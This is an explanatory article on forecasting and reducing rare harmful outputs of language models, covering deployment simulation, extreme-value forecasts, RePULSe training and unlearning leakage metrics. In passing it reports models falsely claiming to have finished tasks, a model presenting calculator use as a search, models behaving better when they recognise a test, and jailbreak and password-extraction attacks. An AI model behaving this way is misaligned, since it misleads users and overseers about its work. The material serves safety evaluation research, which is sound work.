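Random sampling weights each kind of prompt by its share of traffic. A kind that makes up 2% of traffic will make up about 2% of the sample, so nobody has to sort the prompts or estimate w(x) and p(x) separately.

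The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may ask riskier questions in temporary chats, so the rates could differ for ChatGPT as a whole.

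The forecasts for GPT-5.4 cover 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as hate and extremism, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team registered its predictions publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The model had already been released by then, so the new predictions came too late for a developer to use in deciding whether to release it.

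### How good the forecasts were

The best-known result is about predicting whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where the team could also make a prediction from challenging prompts. The team predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) using the simulation and in 7 (54%) using the challenging prompts.

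Three of those cases concern extremism, and they account for half of the challenging prompts' six misses. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts about extremism, so that test wrongly predicted no change all three times. The simulation was right each time, but its before and after rates differed by only 0.5 or 0.6 per 100,000, or about one answer in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. If the smaller changes count too, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27, as a table by Williams and colleagues shows. The simulation still does better, but its lead is much smaller than in the headline figures. No developer knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

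OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the predicted rates themselves. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

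A much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, did about as well on average for GPT-5.4 as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer still can't rely on the simpler forecast, because it can never predict that a new model will be worse.

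To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations. The model and the traffic now matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Differences in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the answers with different software from the system that serves users, a problem it says it has since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

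Models can often recognise an artificial test and may behave better when they do, which could affect p(x). Replayed conversations also help with this problem. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from each group of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI tested the tool simulator mentioned earlier, which is a language model, on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator was given extra material, such as the original session and the code as it stood at the time, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50%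 expected from guessing.

### A version for outsiders

Only a developer can replay its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT models. They regenerated the last answer in 100,000 conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the method also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

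Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could tell a common failure from a very rare one, but usually couldn't tell whether a new model was twice as bad as the old one. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six types of failure most closely tied to agents than for the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

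Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This could mean that a model's average behaviour in ordinary chats predicts how it behaves under pressure. It could also mean that common, minor failures largely determine Petri's overall scores, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which is right.

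### What a simulation is too small to find

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The samples from three of the four models each contained about 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs once in every 200,000 messages on average, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no cases, but a service with a billion messages a day would produce about 5,000 cases daily.

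Larger samples lower this floor, but only in proportion to their size. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it is 1,000 times as severe as a failure that occurs once in 10,000, the two contribute equally to expected harm, but the rarer one's estimated contribution from the simulation would probably be zero.

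For this reason, OpenAI keeps its adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people or models try to make a system fail. These tests can find a grave failure no matter how rare it is in normal traffic, but they don't show how often it will happen. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more risky conversations and then correct for the imbalance, as importance sampling does. This would still miss failures that occur only when people use a new feature, because the old conversations contain no examples of its use.

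### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a much shorter record. One of its main theorems says that, as a sample grows, the distribution of its largest value (after rescaling) can approach only three types of curve, if it approaches any. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs is the type known as the Gumbel distribution. Their method has five steps:

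1. Collect m test queries from the same source as the queries that the model will get after release.
2. Estimate p(x), the probability of the unwanted behaviour, for each query.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S ≈ aψ + b. For a Gumbel distribution, the upper end of this graph is nearly straight.
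5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives the score that one query in n should reach, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

With these scores, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁵. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 4.17 and the next to 3.47, where p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer would therefore forecast from a test with 1,000 queries that the worst of 100,000 queries will be about 34 times as likely to cause harm as the worst one in the test. The developer can make this forecast even if the test produced no harmful answers, as long as it can calculate such small probabilities.

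To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000, which was up to 900 times as large. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to represent 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecast. Forecasts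 that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

### One fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm

The main weakness of this experiment is its measure of harm. Estimating p(x) by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous information. They didn't count the same information worded differently. This makes the probabilities far too low as estimates of harm, and the query most likely to produce that exact sentence may not be the most dangerous one.

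In a smaller check with real samples, they took 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. But the probabilities in this check were much higher, and the forecasts extended less far, to at most 10,000 queries. The key term is also only a rough measure of harm.

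Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) directly instead of using the fixed sentence, which importance sampling makes computationally feasible. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings written by Grok-3 to a test set and 70% to a set representing future queries. They then applied their threshold formula, 1 − P(p(x) ≤ τ)^n, to n future queries, estimating P(p(x) ≤ τ) as the share of test queries with p(x) at or below τ. The predictions closely matched the results for the set representing future queries at several thresholds.

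Each request had 25 wordings, and the split was random, so practically every request had some wordings in the test set. The experiment shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests. The method also doesn't extrapolate beyond the probabilities found in the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeded τ, the predicted risk would be zero for any number of future queries. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.13% of all queries could still exceed τ, and at that rate 5,000 new queries would almost certainly include at least one that did. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues, which could solve this problem.

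### When a rare kind of prompt is missing

A straight line fitted to the ten riskiest test queries forecasts well only if the riskiest future queries are of the same kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on WildChat messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and used a small set of messages to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

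They explain how a missing kind of prompt causes such errors. In another of their experiments, prompts try to get a model to reveal a secret password, and 0.32% of them end in text designed to break the model. A test with 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries with one set of instructions to one model, so the queries were probably more alike than real messages are. This may be why their forecasts were less often too low.

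Adding more test queries from the same narrow source doesn't solve this problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, argue that the probability of a rare behaviour is a property of a model together with a stated distribution of prompts. They generate prompts from an artificial distribution and approach the rare event in stages, each time searching near the worst prompts found so far for worse ones. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the event has a probability of 0.1%. Even for the same model, the probabilities of very long and repetitive answers varied substantially with the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use.

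### An average rate and a worst case

Deployment Simulation produces an average rate, while Jones and colleagues mainly forecast the single worst query. A simulation would give models A and B from the earlier comparison the same rate, 1%. But A spreads its risk evenly, so the worst of a million queries has a p of 1%, while B always fails on a few prompts, so its worst query has a p of 100%. Anyone who finds one of those prompts can share it, and it will work every time.

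The worst query reveals just as little about the total number of harmful answers. Over a million messages, each of these models would give about 10,000 harmful answers, and a query that always gets one adds only one to that total if a single person sends it once. A company therefore needs to know the average probability of a harmful answer for harms that add up across users, and the worst-case probability for harms that someone can cause with one reliable prompt.

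Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer, but at the scale of a popular chatbot that chance is close to 100% for all but the rarest failures.

### When traffic changes after release

A forecast from old conversations can't include the new uses that a new model attracts. If new kinds of prompt replace a share s of the traffic, the average rate can rise by at most s, even if the model answers all of them harmfully. In the imaginary service above, replacing 0.1% of messages could raise the rate from about 0.035% to at most about 0.135%, nearly four times as high. An ordinary shift would usually raise it much less.

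In OpenAI's data, changes in traffic between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a moderate effect, causing errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. The median failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation. They also warn that these results don't show how well the method would work after a big jump in what a model can do. The WildChat results suggest it would work badly, since old chats predicted ordinary failures fairly well but failures in agents' work very poorly.

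The worst-query forecast has no such limit, because one new prompt with a p of 100% makes it wrong, even if that prompt is one message in a billion. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of queries is large enough. In the password experiment, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack more than quadrupled the squared error. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

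After release, a developer can correct the average by running the grader on each week's conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest p(x) in live traffic as a warning of how close the model is to a serious failure. To do this, the developer must estimate p(x) for real messages as well as grade the answers users received, because a prompt that causes harm once in 20 tries will usually get a harmless answer the first time someone sends it.

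## Training that improves one metric and not the other

When developers find that a model gives harmful answers, they usually train it further, which changes p(x) itself. Some of these changes greatly improve one metric but barely affect the other. The table shows three hypothetical examples.

| Change in p(x) | Expected-harm score | Presence at k = 100 | Presence at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
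| From 10% to 1% on every prompt | 10% → 1% | 99.997% → 63% | about 100% → 99.996% |
| From 2% on every prompt to 50% on 4% of prompts and zero on the rest | 2% → 2% | 87% → 4% | about 100% → 4% |
| From 1% to 0.01% on every prompt | 1% → 0.01% | 63% → 1% | 99.996% → 9.5% |

Cutting p from 10% to 1% on every prompt prevents 90% of the harm in ordinary use, but practically every prompt still fails a presence test at k = 1,000. The cut also slows attackers, who then need 100 tries on average instead of 10. It makes little difference only to attackers who can make 100 tries as easily as 10, such as those who run downloaded weights on their own computers.

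Concentrating the same risk on fewer prompts, as in model B compared with model A, lowers the presence score, but ordinary users get as many harmful answers as before. It can still be a useful first step, because the developer can then find and block the bad 4% of prompts. If the developer doesn't block them, an attacker who finds one needs two tries on average, instead of 50, to get a harmful answer.

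Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% makes each answer a hundred times less likely to be harmful, and about 99% of prompts now pass the presence test at k = 100. But someone who sends any of these prompts 10,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. The presence score is therefore a fair description of a service that limits people to 100 tries, but it is misleading for a model with downloadable weights. Using the 500-sample estimates that Angell and colleagues developed, a developer can detect a p of this size and check how much risk the presence test misses.

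A developer who trained only to pass a presence test could make a model more harmful. Suppose p starts at 0.5% on every prompt, and training lowers it to 0.01% on 90% of prompts but raises it to 10% on the rest. Presence at k = 100 falls from 39% to 11%, while the expected-harm score doubles to 1%. Presence at k = 5 rises from 2.5% to 4.1%, so publishing results at several values of k would reveal the problem.

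### Why training on average reward neglects rare answers

In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, each sampled answer y changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(r(y) − b) · ∇ log P(y | x)

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, b is a typical reward for the prompt, and ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the answer more likely. If r(y) is below b, the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

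Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning lowers a bad answer's probability directly only when the model samples that answer. Otherwise the probability falls only as a side effect, when other answers become more likely or the model generalises from similar bad ones. As training succeeds, bad answers appear less often, and the model gets fewer chances to learn from them. In one of their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning sampled about 400,000 answers. A type of harmful answer with a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt would have had a 67% chance of never appearing among them.

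Suppose a model chooses between a safe and a harmful answer, and is trained with plain gradient steps on the average reward. Progress slows as p, the probability of the harmful answer, falls. The log-odds of the harmful answer fall at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. A small change in the log-odds changes p by about p times as much, so p falls at a rate proportional to p², and 1/p rises at a constant rate. Cutting p from 10% to 1% raises 1/p by 90, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raises it by 900, so each tenfold cut takes ten times as much training as the one before. The slowdown may be milder in practice because real training software rescales its steps and real models generalise between answers.

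### Looking for bad answers during training

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad answers so that the main model can learn to avoid them. Each training step has five parts:

1. The second model, which can start as a copy of the main one, writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them. Each answer gets a weight proportional to P(y | x) · e^(−βr(y)) / Q(y | x), where P is the main model, Q is the second model and β sets how strongly low rewards count. The weights correct for the difference between the two models, as in importance sampling, and favour bad answers that the main model is still fairly likely to give.
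3. Training moves the second model towards the answers with the highest weights.
4. The main model writes its own answers to the same prompt.
5. Training updates the main model with the ordinary loss from its own answers and an added loss from the second model's answers.

The combined loss, which training minimises, is

ordinary loss + α · Σ wᵢ · log P(yᵢ | x)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and α sets the importance of the added part. In the two-way example, the added loss lowers z at a nearly constant rate however small p is, so each tenfold cut takes about the same amount of training.

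An earlier version applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the second model's answers as well. Almost all of these were bad, so the least bad ones counted as above average and became more likely. The main model soon learned to give poor answers. The final version lowers the probability of all the second model's answers.

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a small model, DistilGPT2, which completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output was bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of all bad outputs exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

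Two standard methods, PPO and a form of REINFORCE, cut this probability quickly at first but made little further progress. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer who looked only at the average would have had no reason to prefer one.

The writing was poor despite the high average reward. By the end of training, typical outputs included "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier didn't label as toxic. Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model moves too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, even the model with the highest possible penalised reward gives some bad answers, so any model that gives fewer must have a lower penalised reward. The useful comparison is then how much average performance each method loses for the same reduction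 in bad answers.

### Results with longer answers

Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in two further experiments. In both, they trained models on 20,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, and tested the models on other prompts from the same sources.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
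| Usual range of rewards | about −7 to 7 | about −10 to 10 |
| Cut-off for a bad answer | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe offered a better trade-off in both experiments than the alternatives, which included REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards and a version of RePULSe without the second model. In the first experiment, it had this advantage only in configurations with low rates of bad answers. Using CVaR, the average over the worst answers, led to similar conclusions. CVaR covered the worst 0.01% of answers in the first experiment and the worst 0.3% in the second. The worst 0.01% of 50,000 answers is only five, so the ten training runs were important.

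The researchers also attacked the trained models with GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to a request. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of ten attacked requests and counted an attack as successful if any answer scored below the cut-off. This is a presence metric at k = 1,000. RePULSe appeared to lower it and so may help on both metrics, but with only ten requests, one successful attack changes a model's score by 10 percentage points.

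RePULSe takes roughly twice as much computation per step because both models have to write answers, so Zhao and colleagues gave the other methods twice as many updates. RePULSe still did better, but only where ordinary training had little left to improve. With weaker penalties, when the models still had much to gain from more training, the ordinary methods did much better. A developer with limited computing power should therefore finish most of the ordinary training before using RePULSe.

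The second model is also itself a hazard, because its training makes it more harmful. Zhao and colleagues consider the risk small for models of this size but warn that a capable model could do significant damage if someone stole or released it.

### Unlearning and repeated questions

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. The developer specifies a forget set, such as private facts or copyrighted text, and a retain set of things the model should still know. The developer wants to prevent answers that reveal something from the forget set, because one such answer can do nearly all the damage.

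*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures unlearning by the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the presence metric at k, with leaks in place of harm. With graded scores, it resembles the expected maximum toxicity from *RealToxicityPrompts*. *Leak@k* calculates results for k up to 128 by applying the subset formula to 200 sampled answers per question.

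One of their benchmarks, TOFU, contains questions about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all of them and then has to forget 20 of them, who are the subject of 400 questions. A language model checks whether each answer implies the correct one. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B at a temperature of 1 without truncation. NPO, BLUR-NPO, LoUK and RULE are unlearning methods.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
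|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on a single answer, 0.049 against 0.109. It still leaks slightly less with 64 answers per question (k = 64), but at k = 128 it leaks more, 0.602 against 0.552. LoUK's leaks, though rarer, must be spread across more questions. Between 64 and 128 answers, the share of questions that hadn't leaked fell by 23% for LoUK and 11% for BLUR-NPO, so the gap would probably keep growing for a while as k increases.

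Random variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain the reversal. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the measurement 25 times for one model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was 0.7 percentage points, compared with a gap of 5 points here. The ranking could still change with another set of authors.

### A baseline from a model that never saw the data

The retrained model's training data covered the other 180 authors but not the 20 in the forget set. It still scores 0.169 at k = 1 and 0.622 at k = 128. Some of its correct answers must be lucky guesses or inferences from the wording of the question, and the scorer may have wrongly marked others as correct. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing alone gives the right answer 25% of the time on one try, and at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

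A score of about 0.6 at k = 128 is therefore no evidence that a model remembers anything about these authors. LoUK and BLUR-NPO score below the retrained model at k = 128, although sampling still produces "leaks" on more than half the questions. Their lower scores don't prove that they have forgotten everything either, because a model could remember some answers and guess less often on the others.

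The comparison also shows that a larger k isn't always more informative. The model before unlearning scores 12 points higher than the retrained one at k = 1, 28 points higher at k = 32 and 26 points higher at k = 128. Beyond about 32 answers, more sampling adds more lucky guesses from the retrained model than leaks from the original. Safety tests could use a similar baseline. If a model without any dangerous knowledge fails 60% of the prompts at some k, another model's score of 65% is much less worrying than it looks.

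A model can also score very low because training has damaged its ability to answer. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% for every k, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When given an option for not knowing the answer, it chose that option 94% of the time. When it had to write its own answers, it often produced gibberish, and its leak score was zero. Only a separate test of its remaining abilities would reveal that it had become almost useless on the subject.

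### What temperature and top-p do to forgotten facts

Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the tests with different values of temperature and top-p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. When top-p was 1, leakage clearly grew with k, even at a temperature of 0.2. On a second benchmark, built from BBC news articles, raising either setting increased leakage, but top-p again had the larger effect.

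This is probably because top-p at 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so most answers are close to greedy ones. In one example, an unlearned model was asked for the price of a driving test. After the pound sign, the first correct digit had an average probability of 18%, so top-p at 0.2 would usually exclude it. But once the model had written most of the price, the correct final digit had a probability of 86%, so one unlikely token was enough to recover the rest.

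A developer could therefore get a much better presence score by fixing top-p at 0.2, with no further unlearning, but anyone with the weights could change that setting.

The average again hides much of the change between greedy and sampled answers. For NPO, 19% of the questions leaked under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of the sampled answers leaked at a temperature of 1. Sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7% for questions with safe greedy answers and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% for the rest. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, but the presence score rose to 0.745 at k = 128.

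### Making the answers less random

Another approach is to train the model to be more certain of its answers about the forget set. In an earlier paper, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, do this with a penalty on entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities q(v) are:

H = −Σ q(v) · log q(v)

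Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, and a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06. The training loss is

unlearning loss + λ_f · (entropy on the forget set) + λ_r · (entropy on the retain set)

with a positive λ_f and a small negative λ_r. The first penalty makes answers about forgotten material nearly identical, and the second term keeps answers to other questions varied. As a further protection, the system switches to a temperature of 0 whenever the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens exceeds a threshold.

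The entropy penalty alone can improve a presence score without reducing average leakage. Suppose 80% of questions leak 10% of the time and the other 20% leak 60% of the time. The average is 20%, and presence at k = 10 is 72%. If the penalty makes the model always give whichever kind of answer was more likely, leaking or non-leaking, the first group never leaks and the second always does. The average is still 20%, but presence falls to 20% at every k. The unlearning loss therefore has to make the more likely answer safe before the entropy penalty makes the model always give it.

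Scholten and colleagues also propose a quick score for use during development, the average leakage plus twice its standard deviation. For a question that leaks completely or not at all, this is p + 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a leak. A question that leaks half the time scores 1.5, while one that always leaks scores 1. Training that makes a leak certain can therefore improve this score, so developers should check the average separately.

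In their own tests, a stronger penalty reduced the variation between answers to forget-set questions to nearly zero, with little effect on the model's general usefulness. The negative term on the retain set preserved the variety of unrelated answers. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues added the penalty to NPO, leakage rose from 0.206 to 0.246 at k = 1 and from 0.745 to 0.764 at k = 128.

This may not have been a fair test. Their version's learning rate was a tenth of the one they list for plain NPO, and their description doesn't include the retain-set entropy term or the switch to a temperature of 0. The model was also still far from deterministic. If it had always given the same answer to a question, its score would have been the same at every k instead of tripling. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a penalty strong enough to do what Scholten and colleagues intended.

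### Training on the leaks themselves

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, adds the model's own leaks to its training data. On TOFU, it works as follows:

1. Unlearn the forget set with an ordinary method.
2. Sample 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. Use the scorer to find the answers that match the true one. Add those from the forget set to the material to forget, and those from the retain set to the material to keep.
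4. Train on the enlarged sets, then repeat from step 2, for three rounds in total.

The whole process takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. Like RePULSe, it trains directly on bad answers, but it has no second model to find them. If 1% of the answers to a question contain a leak, 20 samples have only an 18% chance of including one, so the method has fewer leaks to train on as it succeeds.

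RULE's scores on TOFU are far below those of every other method in the table, and it also did best on the retain set. Its scores are also far below those of the retrained model, which never saw these authors. The retrained model gives a correct answer on the first try 17% of the time, while RULE does so 0.1% of the time, so RULE must have learned to avoid the right answers. This would be welcome for weapon instructions, but it could leak private facts, because a model that never gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question reveals that answer.

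On the news benchmark, RULE improved one metric and worsened the other. The researchers started from the BLUR-NPO model and scored each answer by how much of the true answer's wording it contained. The score at k = 128 fell from 0.79 to 0.68, but the score at k = 1, which is the average over single answers, rose from 0.12 to 0.15. The score on material the model should have kept also fell, from 0.24 to 0.20. Someone worried about a persistent questioner might accept this, but for people who ask once, the new model is slightly worse on both leakage and retention.

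### Whether the gains carry over

Training on a presence metric uses a particular k, set of prompts and judge, and the gain may not hold for others.

RULE's gain on TOFU extended to larger values of k, at least up to a point. Training used 20 samples per question, and the score was still only 0.041 at k = 128, though it was rising faster by then. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the curve 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ) to each method's scores, where L₁ is the score at k = 1 and a smaller γ means slower growth. For RULE, the curve gives about 0.030 at k = 128, below the measured 0.041. If the share of questions without a leak kept shrinking as it did between 64 and 128 answers, the score would reach about 0.11 at k = 10,000.

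Evidence from training on CVaR also suggests that the choice of tail matters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* compares versions of a very small model, some trained on the worst 10% of their answers to each prompt and others on the worst 90%, which is close to the average. On a safety task where higher scores are better, training on the worst 90% gave a score of 8.74 over the worst 80% of answers but only 5.57 over the worst 20%. Training on the worst 10% gave higher scores on both measures, at 9.14 and 8.48. In a task about writing positive film reviews, however, training on the worst 10% appeared to lower average quality, with a score of 0.79 against 0.89 over the worst 80%, although these results varied widely between runs.

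New prompts are a harder test than the ones used in training. RULE used the same TOFU questions for training and testing, so its near-zero score doesn't show that the model would withstand a new question about the same author. For the news benchmark, the researchers generated separate training questions from the articles and checked that none appeared in the test. The improvement at k = 128 was 11 percentage points, much smaller than on TOFU, but the model, scorer and starting point also differed, so the new questions may not be the only reason. RePULSe was tested on held-out prompts, but they came from the same sources as its training prompts.

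The judge is the least tested of the three. In RePULSe, the reward model that guided training also classified answers as bad in the test, so if it rated a harmful answer too highly, training would not target that answer and the test would not count it. The same applies to RULE on TOFU, where one scorer both selected the leaks for training and measured the leaks that remained. If the scorer missed a fact in unusual wording, the model could keep leaking that fact with no effect on its score.

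*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* includes a partial check with a separate judge, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the safety task, the untrained model never won a comparison with the trained one, so the effect of training was detectable with a different judge. But the check didn't compare the versions trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of answers, so it can't confirm the large gap between them in the tail. For RULE, a developer could rescore the existing 200 answers per question with a judge that wasn't used in training, which would take far less compute than retraining the model.
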